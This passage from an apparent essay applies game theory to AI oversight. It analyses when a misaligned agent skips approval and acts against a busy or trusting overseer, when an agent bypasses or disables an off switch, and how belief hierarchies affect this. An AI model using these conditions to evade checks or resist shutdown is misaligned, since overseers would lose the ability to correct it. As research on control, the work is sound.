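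In that game, Bob never plays on under either ordering, but what Ann would have concluded if he had still determines the outcome. An overseer's logs of uneventful runs may therefore contain no direct evidence of its priorities, even though those priorities explain why the runs were uneventful. In games where players observe every move, however, the orderings agree if the shared belief is only that everyone will follow one particular course of play.

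### Mistakes and intentions

Because Battigalli and De Vito separate plans from behaviour, the overseer can accept that the agent did something it had not planned and still keep its view of the agent's preferences and expectations.

Taking every move as intentional can require strange assumptions about what the agent believed. In one of Battigalli and De Vito's examples, Bob is certain that Ann will leave the game at her first move, but she stays. If Bob assumes she meant to stay, he has to conclude that she is what they call a "simpleton", who expects him to stay until the end, so he stays this turn and leaves on his next. If he thinks she slipped, he expects her to leave at her next chance, so he leaves immediately.

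Strict priorities are needed only when the overseer gave the agent's move no chance at all. If it gave each explanation some probability, the chain rule determines how far to believe each one. Suppose format-1 agents think O1 and O2 equally likely. They intend to hand back, but would choose A1 if they found themselves continuing. Format-2 agents are confident of O2 and continue on purpose. If 5% of format-1 agents continue by mistake, the overseer's probability that it has seen such a mistake is:

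0.9 × 0.05 ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) ≈ 31%

The overseer then gets about 0.31 from O1 and 2.07 from O2, so it chooses O2. It would choose O1 only if the slip rate were at least one in three. If format-2 agents also intended to hand back and slipped equally often, continuing would give the overseer no information about preferences, and its belief would stay at 90%.

An overseer with data on how often agents of each kind slip should use these calculations before any rule about priorities, but it will seldom have such data for a new agent. A rule that favours rational explanations suits an agent with a good record of carrying out long plans, while a rule that favours slips suits one whose tools often fail. Neither a good planning record nor a history of tool failures gives the overseer much reason to keep its belief about the agent's preferences. Past good behaviour also gives little reason if both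 kinds of agent would have behaved the same way until now, so the first move on which they differ should count heavily.

Catonini sees a close connection between priorities and the idea that one explanation is infinitely more likely than another, but leaves that connection for later work. On that reading, a strict priority is an extreme version of the calculation above, and an overseer should adopt one only if it is willing to ignore the actual slip rate.

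### Announcing how surprises will be read

An overseer could tell the agent in advance how it will interpret an unexpected move. The effects described here are inferences from the theory, based on the invented payoffs of the two-type game.

Suppose the overseer announces that it will treat continuing as the sign of a format-2 agent and choose O2. If the agents believe this, the format-1 agent hands back and the format-2 agent continues with A2, so the overseer's inference is correct. If nine in ten agents are format-1, the overseer gets an average of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. If it instead announces that it will go on assuming a format-1 agent and choose O1, the format-1 agent continues and the format-2 agent hands back. This inference is also correct, but the overseer gets an average of only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1.

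If the overseer announces that it will treat continuing as a slip by a format-1 agent and choose O1, it gets the same 1.1. But here the announcement makes that interpretation false, because a format-1 agent that expects the overseer to excuse the move continues on purpose.

The announcement of O2 is also more credible than it would be with only one preference type. In the original hand-back game, a rational agent that believed the announcement would not continue. If the agent did continue, an overseer that gave priority to rationality would conclude that the agent had not believed the announcement, expect A1, and choose O1 instead. In the two-type game, a rational format-2 agent that believes the announcement does continue. The overseer can therefore still believe both that the agent is rational and that it believed the announcement, so it has reason to choose O2 as announced, whichever belief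 it gives priority to.

The overseer may still suspect that some format-1 agents ignored the announcement and continued in the hope of O1. When it is 90% sure that it faces a format-1 agent, it will carry out the policy as long as it thinks that fewer than a third of such agents did this. If it were 99% sure, it would back down once it thought that a little over 3% had. The more confident the overseer is about the agent's preferences, the smaller this share has to be for it to back down.

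An agent may also believe part of a policy and doubt the rest. In a three-player game from Catonini, Ann and Bob want Cleo to choose an option that gives her 4, and threaten to coordinate against her if she doesn't. If she refuses, she chooses between a game in which she can get at most 3.9 and one in which she can get 8.1. If Ann and Bob think she believed the promise of 4 and doubted only the threat, they must conclude that she is aiming for 8.1. Carrying out the threat in that game is against their interests, so it doesn't deter her. If the promised outcome gave her only 3.6, the threat would be easier to believe, because the hope of 3.9 would also explain a refusal. Ann and Bob could then expect her to choose the first game, where the threat is still worth carrying out.

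## How many levels of belief the results need

The theorems on rationalisability assume common belief in rationality, which has infinitely many levels. An overseer could hardly confirm that an AI agent meets this condition, and might struggle to confirm even the third level. But each conclusion needs only enough levels to support the rounds of deletion used to reach it, and conclusions in the checking game need few.

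### Counting the levels

A misaligned agent asks for approval if it thinks its overseer is probably diligent. This follows if the agent is rational and believes that the overseer is rational, which is one level of belief in rationality. Without that belief, the agent would have no reason to expect a diligent overseer to check. The agent's view of what the overseer believes about it doesn't matter, because a diligent overseer checks whatever it believes about the agent.

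A misaligned agent acts if it knows that its overseer is busy and that the overseer thinks the agent is probably aligned. This result needs two levels of belief. The agent must believe that the overseer is rational and that the overseer believes the agent is rational. Without the second belief, the agent might expect the overseer to check out of worry that even an aligned agent would act.

Neither conclusion requires certainty. Suppose the agent gives probability d to a diligent overseer, and thinks such an overseer would check with probability r. It then puts the chance of a check at d × r or more, and compares this with ½. For d × r to exceed ½, r has to be above about 0.83 if d is 0.6, but only above about 0.56 if d is 0.9.

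If an agent expects its overseer to think it is aligned, it acts as long as it thinks the overseer is more than 50% likely to trust it. At 70%, for example, acting has an expected payoff of 3 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.8, compared with 1 for asking. If the overseer is 90% sure that the agent is aligned, it trusts the agent as long as it thinks an aligned agent is more than 56% likely to ask. The players' doubts don't multiply along the chain, because each player makes a definite choice, so an overseer that is only just confident enough to trust the agent still trusts it.

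The same count for the original hand-back game, in which everyone knows the payoffs, also gives two levels, but with less room for doubt:

| Conclusion | Levels of belief in rationality | What the agent must believe |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned agent asks a probably diligent overseer | One | A check is more than ½ likely |
| A misaligned agent acts when a busy overseer probably thinks it is aligned | Two | Trust is more than ½ likely |
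| The agent continues in the hand-back game | Two | O1 is more than ⅔ likely |

In the hand-back game, the overseer must also still believe that the agent is rational after the agent's first move. After seeing the agent continue, the overseer chooses O1 only if it then gives A1 a probability of at least ¾.

### The electronic mail game

The reasoning in the checking game is short because it soon reaches a player with only one sensible choice, either a diligent overseer or an aligned agent. When such a player is many steps away, the outcome can depend on distant levels of belief. The standard example is Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989). *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) gives a version with convenient numbers, which works equally well for an agent and an overseer.

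Each player decides whether to go ahead with a switch to a new system or hold back. Holding back gives 0. Going ahead gives θ if the other player also goes ahead, and θ − 1 if the other holds back. If the other goes ahead with probability p, the expected payoff from going ahead is:

pθ + (1 − p)(θ − 1) = θ − 1 + p

If everyone knows that θ is ⅖, going ahead is a best response when p is at least ⅗. Both choices are then rationalisable for both players.

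Now suppose that θ is equally likely to be ⅖ or −⅖, and only the agent learns which. If θ is ⅖, the agent's computer automatically sends the overseer a message. Every message that arrives triggers an automatic reply, but each message, including replies, has a 50% chance of going missing. When a message goes missing, the exchange stops and both players choose.

1. An agent that learns θ is −⅖ holds back, because going ahead would give it less than 0 whatever the overseer did.
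2. An overseer that has received nothing thinks it ⅔ likely that θ is −⅖. It therefore expects the agent to hold back with at least that probability, and holds back too.
3. An agent that has sent one message and received no reply thinks it ⅔ likely that its message went missing, since the chance of this was ½ and the chance that only the reply went missing was ¼. If the message went missing, the overseer has received nothing and holds back. The agent therefore holds back.

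The third step repeats for every further message, so nobody ever goes ahead. A player that has sent or received ten messages in all knows that θ is ⅖, knows that the other player knows it, and so on through ten levels, but still holds back.

More reliable messages don't help. If each message goes missing with probability ε, a player still waiting for a reply gives this probability to its own last message having gone missing:

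ε ÷ (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1 ÷ (2 − ε)

This is always above 50%. Even with a loss rate of 1%, the player thinks the other is less than 50% likely to go ahead, but it needs that probability to be 60%.

Weinstein and Yildiz then replace −⅖ with 6/5, keeping the 50% loss rate. An agent that learns θ is 6/5 goes ahead whatever the overseer does. An overseer that has received no message thinks 6/5 is ⅔ likely and goes ahead too, and the same steps lead every player to go ahead. After ten messages, the players in both versions agree through ten levels that θ is ⅖, but their choices in one version are the opposite of those in the other because of a value, −⅖ or 6/5, that each of them knows to be false.

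The results would not affect players who reason only a few steps. In the version where everyone holds back, the deletion procedure takes twelve rounds to rule out going ahead for a player with ten messages, so such a player could still go ahead if their belief in the other's rationality extended to only three levels.

### Common belief with some doubt

The electronic mail game might suggest that anything short of common knowledge is useless, but this depends on how the players fall short of it. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, says that a player p-believes an event if the player gives it a probability of at least p. Let Bᵖ(E) mean that both players p-believe E. An event is common p-belief, a concept that Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced in 1989, if all of these hold:

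Bᵖ(E), Bᵖ(Bᵖ(E)), Bᵖ(Bᵖ(Bᵖ(E))), and so on

Monderer and Samet found a way to establish common p-belief without checking infinitely many conditions. They call an event p-evident if, whenever it happens, both players p-believe that it has happened. An event E is common p-belief exactly when some p-evident event has happened and both players p-believe E whenever that p-evident event happens.

For example, suppose someone posts a notice about the new system, and the agent and the overseer each have an independent 95% chance of reading it. The event that both have read it is 0.95-evident, because a player who has read the notice is 95% sure that the other has too. If the notice convinces its readers that the switch is worthwhile, then when both have read it, they have common 0.95-belief that the switch is worthwhile, even if neither confirms having read the notice.

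Private messages can't achieve this for any p of ½ or more. In any event where both players know that the switch is worthwhile, some player has the fewest messages. That player thinks there is a more than 50% chance that the other has even fewer, which would be outside the event. So the event is not p-evident.

Oyama (2015), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, explains how this affects play. A pair of choices is p-dominant if each player's choice is a best response whenever that player assigns at least probability p to the other making their choice in the pair. When θ is ⅖, going ahead together is ⅗-dominant, so there is an equilibrium in which both go ahead whenever it is common ⅗-belief that both are sure of these payoffs. The notice would more than meet this condition. Holding back can also remain rationalisable, so common p-belief keeps cooperation possible but doesn't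 guarantee it.

Extra private information can destroy common p-belief. If the switch is 99% likely to be worthwhile and neither side can learn more, it is common 0.99-belief that the switch is worthwhile. If the agent then learns the truth and the two sides exchange messages with a 1% loss rate, it is no longer common p-belief that the switch is worthwhile, for any p of ½ or more. One of Morris's examples has this structure.

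Another of Morris's examples shows why asking about one level at a time can be misleading. Six states are equally likely, and a claim is true in states 1, 2 and 3. The agent can't tell state 1 from state 2, or 5 from 6, but can identify states 3 and 4. The overseer can only tell whether the state is in the group 1, 3 and 4 or in the group 2, 5 and 6. Suppose the state is 3. The overseer gives probability ⅔ to the claim, ⅔ to the agent 0.6-believing it, ⅔ to the agent 0.6-believing that the overseer 0.6-believes it, and so on. But state 3 is the only state where all these statements are true, and the overseer gives it probability only ⅓, so the claim is not common 0.6-belief. An evaluator who asked the two sides about each level separately would still get a fairly confident yes every time.

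### What distant beliefs can select

Weinstein and Yildiz show that the electronic mail game is an example of a general result. They treat two belief hierarchies as close if the hierarchies nearly agree at every level up to some high level k, even if they differ beyond it. Their structure theorem applies to any player in a model with finitely many types. For each of the player's rationalisable choices, some hierarchy arbitrarily close to the player's own makes that choice the only rationalisable one. It remains the only one under any sufficiently small further change in belief.

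The checking game gives a simple illustration. Suppose everyone knows that the overseer is busy, and the agent is in fact misaligned. Each row describes a possible belief of the agent:

| Belief | What the agent is certain of | Response it expects | Its only rational choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The overseer is certain the agent is aligned | Trust | Act |
| 2 | The overseer is certain the agent is misaligned and holds belief 1 | Check | Ask |
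| 3 | The overseer is certain the agent is misaligned and holds belief 2 | Trust | Act |
| 4 | The overseer is certain the agent is misaligned and holds belief 3 | Check | Ask |

The table can continue indefinitely. In each new row, the two sides agree about the agent's real preferences through more levels, but the agent's choice keeps alternating. Even an observer who had established the first 20 levels of belief couldn't tell whether the agent would ask or act.

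The general proof similarly starts with players who each have a choice that is best whatever the others do. It then adds players who are sure enough of facing them to have a single best choice, and repeats this until the first k levels match the original hierarchy. To supply the starting players, Weinstein and Yildiz make a richness assumption that each choice is strictly best, whatever the others do, under some payoffs that the players can't entirely rule out. In the checking game, an aligned agent always prefers to ask and a diligent overseer always prefers to check. Richness would also require a possible agent that always prefers to act and a possible overseer that always prefers to trust.

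The theorem means that an overseer can't safely use a refinement of rationalisability, such as a favoured equilibrium, to predict that the agent will ask if only some rationalisable plans have it ask. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that a refinement's prediction survives small errors about beliefs only if it holds for every rationalisable choice, and the overseer could make any such prediction without the refinement. Measuring beliefs to a few more levels doesn't solve the problem.

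The overseer can instead try to make asking the only rationalisable choice, by changing the payoffs or by giving the agent good reason to expect a diligent overseer. Once only one choice is rationalisable, small errors at any level of belief don't change that. The choices that survive k rounds of deletion depend only on the first k levels of belief about payoffs, so errors at higher levels don't affect the first few rounds. This is why the conclusions in the checking game don't depend on beliefs at much higher levels.

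Small uncertainties can also select an outcome without anyone having strange beliefs. Weinstein and Yildiz discuss a version of the joint switch, due to Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, in which each player sees θ with a small private error. Each player's only rationalisable choice is then to go ahead if its estimate is above ½ and hold back if it is below. When θ is ⅖, both hold back. But Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin found that a sufficiently optimistic public forecast leads both to go ahead at ⅖, even though their private estimates are much more accurate. Each player gives the forecast extra weight because it helps predict what the other will do.

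One of the two main ways to resist the theorem is to reject richness. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argues that richness essentially relaxes every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs, which in many settings is an unnecessarily demanding test. Rejecting it wouldn't help much in the checking game, because the alternating table needs only the possibility of an aligned agent. Richness does fail in the hand-back game. If the agent hands the task back, the overseer gets the same payoff from O1 and O2, so neither can be strictly better in every case. To apply the theorem to games with several moves, Weinstein and Yildiz have to add a small chance that a player's move goes wrong.

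The other is to use a stricter definition of closeness. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris count a situation as close only if the assumed payoffs were very likely from the outset. The version of the electronic mail game where everyone goes ahead does not qualify, because the players initially thought θ was only 50% likely to be ⅖. Under this definition, a close situation can select holding back at ⅖, but none can select going ahead. Weinstein and Yildiz accept that this approach matters where the players started from known probabilities. An overseer with reliable statistics on thousands of similar agents might be in that position, but the overseer of a new kind of agent is not.

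### When belief in rationality is not common

The players' beliefs in each other's rationality may also stop at some level, or differ between players. Shi and Naumov's *Uncommon Belief in Rationality* (2024) represents such beliefs as a graph. Each node is a rational player, and an arrow from one to another means that the first believes the second is rational. A path along the arrows is a chain of beliefs about beliefs. Some nodes stand for players who exist only in someone's mind, such as a colleague whom another player wrongly takes to be rational.

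The deletion procedure then runs on the graph. In each round, a player considers only the surviving strategies of the nodes it points to, but allows for any strategy from a player it doesn't believe rational. (Shi and Naumov simplify by deleting a strategy only if another pure strategy strictly dominates it.)

In their example, two adults and a child each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. The winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average of the other two numbers. Under common belief in rationality, five rounds of elimination leave 1 as everyone's only choice. If the adults believe in each other's rationality but think the child might choose anything, they can choose any number from 1 to 5. A rational child who knows that the adults underestimate her can choose any number from 1 to 3. If she instead thinks that all three share a common belief in rationality, she chooses 1.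 Two human reviewers who treat an AI agent as a mere tool could be in the same position as the adults.

Shi and Naumov prove that two players have the same surviving strategies in every game exactly when they hold the same set of belief chains. Their graphs don't include preference types, but the checking game follows the same pattern. The graph needs one arrow, from the agent to the overseer, for a misaligned agent to ask a probably diligent overseer. It needs a second arrow, from that overseer to an agent, for the misaligned agent to act when the overseer thinks the agent is aligned.

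Level-k models also describe chains that stop. Each player responds to someone one level lower, down to a level-0 player, who doesn't reason about others. The usual test is the beauty contest, where players choose numbers from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose 50 on average, level-1 players choose about 33 and level-2 players about 22.

A player who stops at level 2 may be unable to reason any further, or may think that the other player stops at level 1. Liu showed that you can't tell which from the player's choices alone. The difference matters to an overseer, because an agent with limited ability will keep making the same kind of choice, while one with a low opinion of its overseer may change its behaviour as soon as that opinion changes.

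### How far people and language models reason

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, measured people's levels of belief in rationality with ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on their own choice and that of the next player around the ring. People with few levels of belief have no reason to respond to a change in the payoffs of someone far around the ring. Kneeland estimated that 93% of the participants were rational, 71% were also sure that others were rational, 44% held second-order beliefs in rationality as well, and 22% held at least third-order beliefs.

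If overseers resembled these participants, both conclusions about the checking game would hold. A diligent overseer only needs to be rational to check. If the chance of that is 93%, a misaligned agent would ask as long as it thought its overseer was more than 54% likely to be diligent. A busy overseer that thinks the agent is aligned must be rational and also believe that the agent is rational in order to trust it. If the chance of that is 71%, acting would still give a misaligned agent at least 3 × 0.71 − 0.29 = 1.84. Real overseers may reason differently from people in an abstract experiment.

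Strategic players' expectations of non-strategic ones also depend on the game. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, put 72 students into two-person teams and had each write a message to persuade their partner. Assistants then judged each student's level of reasoning from the messages and suggested choices. In the beauty contest, 11 students were clearly level 0 (non-strategic), and their suggested numbers averaged about 50. The others expected level-0 players to average about 58, which was not significantly different. But in a game about undercutting another team's request for money, what the others expected of level-0 players differed significantly from what those players did.

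*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) separates a language model's ability to reason from its beliefs about its opponent. Familiar games are a poor test because models may remember the answers, and in many games different levels lead to the same choice. Zhang and Sarkar therefore built four games in which each level they tested has its own correct choice. In the checking game, some levels share a choice. If a level-0 agent asks and a level-0 overseer trusts, misaligned agents act at levels 1 and 2, ask at levels 3 and 4, and repeat this pattern at higher levels.

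They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct response was one level higher each time. In one condition, they described the opponent's level, which left the model only the reasoning to do. In the other, the model saw 30 of the opponent's past choices and had to infer the level. The table gives the range of the four models' accuracy, using the clearest of the histories:

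| Game | Accuracy with the level described | Accuracy from past choices |
|---|---|---|
| Undercutting another player's request for money | 49–91% | 80.5–90.5% |
| An auction in which losers also pay their bids | 54–92.5% | 10–18% |
| Claiming shares of a fixed total | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Undercutting in a ring of five players | 41–87% | 55–66% |

When the level was described, all the low scores came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Beyond level 4, its answers were usually exactly one level short because it worked out each best response correctly but took one step too few. The other three models were mostly accurate up to level 10, although Gemma did worse at the last two levels. The conclusions about the checking game need far fewer levels than this. Stronger models have since appeared, so these results are better read as a minimum for what models can do.

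Inferring the opponent's level was much harder in three of the four games. The models more often inferred it correctly when their written reasoning considered what the opponent expected of them. For Qwen, accuracy was 30% with such reasoning and 12% without it. This is a correlation, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned this way in only 6% of trials. An agent in the checking game would seldom have a description of its overseer's level, so its ability to infer that level from experience may matter more than how many steps of reasoning it can do.

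When Zhang and Sarkar described the opponent's level to the models, the depth of the models' written reasoning matched the depth of their choices almost perfectly. When the models had to infer the level, the two no longer matched at either end of the range, even with the clearest histories. The models correctly identified a level-0 opponent in writing but chose as if it were several levels deeper. They identified a level-9 opponent almost exactly but made the level-0 choice in 64 of 80 trials. With noisier histories, reasoning and choice didn't match at any level. An overseer who read the reasoning could therefore learn what the agent believed about its opponent and still mispredict its choice. Even where the two match, the written reasoning may not have produced the choice, since the experiment measured only whether they agreed.

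### What people and models expect of each other

Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play a three-person beauty contest for money, once against two other students and once against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The students chose 29 on average against people and 23 against the models. Since the same students played both times, the difference probably reflects their beliefs about their opponents rather than their ability.

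Barak and Costa-Gomes measured ability separately with a two-person version of the game, in which choosing 0 is never worse than any other choice, and with checks that students responded sensibly to known numbers and to their own predictions. Only 16.7% of the students passed all the tests, but they accounted for most of the shift towards lower numbers, mainly by choosing 0 more often. Students who chose 0 against the models said they expected the models to reason well and, more surprisingly, to cooperate.

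In fact both models chose 50. The students had overestimated them, but the mistake did them no harm, because any number below 50 wins against two opponents who choose 50. Even someone who chose 0 would have been closer than the models to the target of 22. People can therefore overestimate an AI system's rationality without getting feedback that would correct them. These models were from 2023, and a student would have better grounds for expecting current ones to reason well.

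Models may make the same mistake about people. The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* describes beauty-contest experiments in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and other models assumed that people were more strategically sophisticated than they are. HSE, the Russian university where some of the researchers work, reports that the models did adjust to descriptions of their opponents, choosing numbers near 0 against participants in a game theory conference and much higher numbers against first-year students. But they failed to identify the dominant strategy in a two-person version, so they had limited ability as well as mistaken beliefs.

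An agent might also fail to learn from experience how deeply its overseer reasons. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesises that larger models reason to higher levels, but that an agent keeps the same level throughout a repeated game.

Overestimating the overseer's depth of reasoning by one level doesn't matter if the agent thinks the overseer is probably diligent, because a diligent overseer checks no matter how deeply it reasons. But if everyone knows that the overseer is busy, the agent's choice can depend on exactly how many levels the overseer reasons. In the table of alternating beliefs, a mistake of one level moves the agent to the next row and reverses its choice.

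## Deferring to an overseer whose preferences are uncertain

In the checking game, an aligned agent asks for approval because its payoff in the table is 1 for asking and 0 for acting. These payoffs don't explain why an agent that wants what its overseer wants would ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed an explanation that a line of work has since built on. If the agent wants to do what is best for the overseer but isn't sure what that is, it can learn from whether the overseer lets it proceed.

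"The Off-Switch Game" responds to the worry that an agent with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once someone has switched it off. As Stuart Russell, one of the paper's co-authors, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

### The value of waiting

The agent is considering an action that is worth U to the overseer. The overseer knows U, while the agent knows only how likely each possible value is. The agent moves first and has three options:

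- It can act at once, bypassing the overseer, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can wait. The overseer then either lets it act, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Both players receive the same payoff. A rational overseer lets the agent act if U is positive and switches it off if U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. Writing E for the average over the agent's beliefs, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], acting is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least as large as either alternative:

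E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose U is equally likely to be +4 or −2. Acting is worth ½ × 4 − ½ × 2 = 1, and waiting is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2. The difference of 1 is the loss the agent expects the overseer to prevent.

Waiting is strictly better whenever the agent thinks U could be positive or negative, even if it is almost sure which. But the advantage can be tiny. An agent that is 99% sure of +4 expects 3.94 from acting and 3.96 from waiting, so acting would be better if asking reduced its expected payoff by more than 0.02.

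The argument also depends on the overseer's choice being related to U. If lightning had a 50% chance of switching off a waiting agent, waiting would be worth only ½ in the first example, and the agent would do better to act.

The off-switch game is a simple assistance game, in which a person and an AI system share a payoff function that only the person knows, and the system has to learn it from the person's actions. Researchers have started to train agents on much larger assistance games. For example, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for a Minecraft environment with over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals (cited in Overman and Bayati, *The Oversight Game*, 2025).

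### Overseers who make mistakes

Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong choice with probability e, whatever the value of U. Waiting is then worth:

½ × 4 × (1 − e) − ½ × 2 × e = 2 − 3e

This is at least 1, the value of acting, only if e is at most ⅓.

In this example, an overseer's excessive caution threatens deference more than excessive permissiveness does. If the overseer stops a good action with probability f and allows a harmful one with probability h, waiting is worth 2 − 2f − h. Waiting is worth the same as acting if the overseer allows everything, but less than acting if the overseer stops every harmful action and also more than half of the good ones.

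The less uncertain the agent is about U, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate from its overseer. If it knew that U was +4, any chance of a mistaken shutdown would be a reason to act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

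They also derive a formula for the case where the agent's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the overseer lets the agent act, π′ its slope, and C the event that the overseer overrides the agent's best guess. The advantage of waiting over the agent's next best option is:

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Waiting is more attractive when the agent is more uncertain and when the overseer's choice depends more strongly on U. The second term is the loss the agent would expect if overrides happened at random.

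Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, drop the normality assumption and show that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics of its beliefs about U and the overseer's irrationality. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that this model treats an irrational person as someone who seeks the worst outcome. The single error rate e has a similar defect, since people usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

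In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, agents were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence they had. Extra uncertainty made them defer more and accomplish less, especially when they had many actions to choose from, so a designer can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues more broadly that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. Whether that loss is acceptable depends partly on how strongly agents would otherwise resist shutdown.

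The agent might also be able to learn U without the overseer. If it could do so without lowering its payoff, disabling the switch, learning U and then deciding would be worth 2, as much as waiting for a perfect overseer and more than waiting for one that sometimes makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their game, in which the overseer's decision is the agent's only source of further information.

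### What the agent has to believe

The basic result needs only one level of belief in rationality, which is that the agent believes the overseer will choose well if asked. The overseer's beliefs about the agent don't matter, because the overseer knows U and has nothing else to work out. In the example, the agent need only think the overseer is at least ⅔ likely to choose correctly.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the overseer's behaviour as given and calculate the agent's best response to it, without using an equilibrium concept. Their result therefore still holds under rationalisability, provided that the overseer's choice must be rational once the agent asks. Without that condition, an overseer certain that the agent will never ask could plan to block good actions and allow harmful ones, since it expects the plan to have no effect. An agent that expected such an overseer would expect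 a payoff of −1 from waiting, so it would act.

Backwards and strong rationalisability both exclude this, because they require a best response at every point in the game. After the first round, the overseer's only remaining plan is to allow the action if U is +4 and stop it if U is −2. The first round also eliminates the agent's option of switching off, because acting has a higher expected payoff whatever the overseer does. In the second round, the agent expects a rational overseer, so only waiting survives.

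The premise that fails for a misaligned agent is that the two sides share their preferences. Suppose the agent gets an extra payoff b whenever the action goes ahead, whether or not this is good for the overseer. Acting is then worth 1 + b to the agent, and waiting for a perfectly rational overseer is worth:

½ × (4 + b) = 2 + b/2

The agent waits if b is less than 2 and acts if b is greater than 2. Below 2, some misalignment is harmless because the agent and the overseer still agree about which actions should go ahead. When b is above 2, the agent wants the action even when it harms the overseer, and a more rational overseer would only be better at stopping it. The agent then needs another reason to wait, such as the penalty for being caught in the checking game.

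### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The off-switch game assumes that the overseer knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent can have good reason to bypass a perfectly rational overseer whose preferences it shares.

In their File Deletion Game, a person wants to delete some files with an AI assistant's help. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has obtained some code for the job, written for either the old version ("legacy") or the new one ("modern"), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The assistant can run the code, ask the person whether to run it, or drop the task for a payoff of 0. Running the code gives both of them:

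| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing from being asked. Running the code is worth −1 on average under version 1.0 and 2 under version 2.0, so the person refuses in the first case and agrees in the second. The expected payoff is ½ × 2 = 1.

The person and the assistant do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The person gives the same answers as before, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1¾. Legacy code does little harm on the wrong system, so asking about it loses more through the person's mistaken refusals than it gains by preventing a failed run.

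Garber and colleagues study optimal policy pairs, meaning those with the highest expected payoff. This solution concept is demanding because it assumes that the players have somehow coordinated on the best pair. The File Deletion Game has another equilibrium, in which the assistant asks only about legacy code and drops the task if the code is modern, while the person agrees only under version 1.0. Neither can gain by changing policy alone, but the expected payoff is only ¾.

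Rationalisability allows still worse outcomes. The assistant might follow the best policy and ask only about modern code, while the person thinks it asks only about legacy code. The person would then agree under version 1.0, where modern code crashes the computer, and refuse under version 2.0, where it would have worked. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 − 5 + 0) ÷ 4 = −¾, which is worse than never running any code. This can happen even when both players are rational, want the same thing, and have common belief in rationality, because they don't share an understanding of what a question means.

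But the assistant's reason for bypassing the person doesn't depend on such an understanding. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who draws no conclusion from being asked, and compare this to level-1 reasoning. In the File Deletion Game, this person refuses under version 1.0 and agrees under version 2.0. An assistant that expects this should run legacy code immediately and ask about modern code, as in the best pair.

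Communication can restore deference. If the assistant can tell the person which code it has, it can always ask, and the person can approve exactly the two combinations that work. The expected payoff is then (3 + 5) ÷ 4 = 2. The person could instead report the operating system and leave the decision to the assistant, with the same result. In general, Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, it always defers in at least one optimal pair. If the overseer can do so, the agent never defers in at least one optimal pair. These results also assume that each side takes the other's messages at face value, which rationalisability alone doesn't guarantee.

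Allowing more communication, but not full communication, can make an agent defer less. However many messages the agent can already send, there is a game in which adding one more changes it from always deferring to hardly ever deferring. Giving the overseer more information can also reduce deference. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant in the best pair always asks if the person sees only the first digit, but asks about only one of the two kinds of code if the person sees the full number. Running the other kind gains 1 under version 1.0 and loses 2 under version 1.1. A person who sees only the first digit refuses under both versions, which is right on balance for that code. A person who sees the full number refuses only under version 1.0, where the code would have worked, so the assistant does better to run it without asking.

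In an optimal pair, the agent's behaviour maximises the overseer's payoff by definition. This behaviour is still a concern because the payoff function may leave out some of what the overseer cares about. An organisation that values keeping control for its own sake would have to include that value in the payoffs before it could trust the conclusion that the agent should sometimes bypass the organisation.

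### Learning preferences from messages

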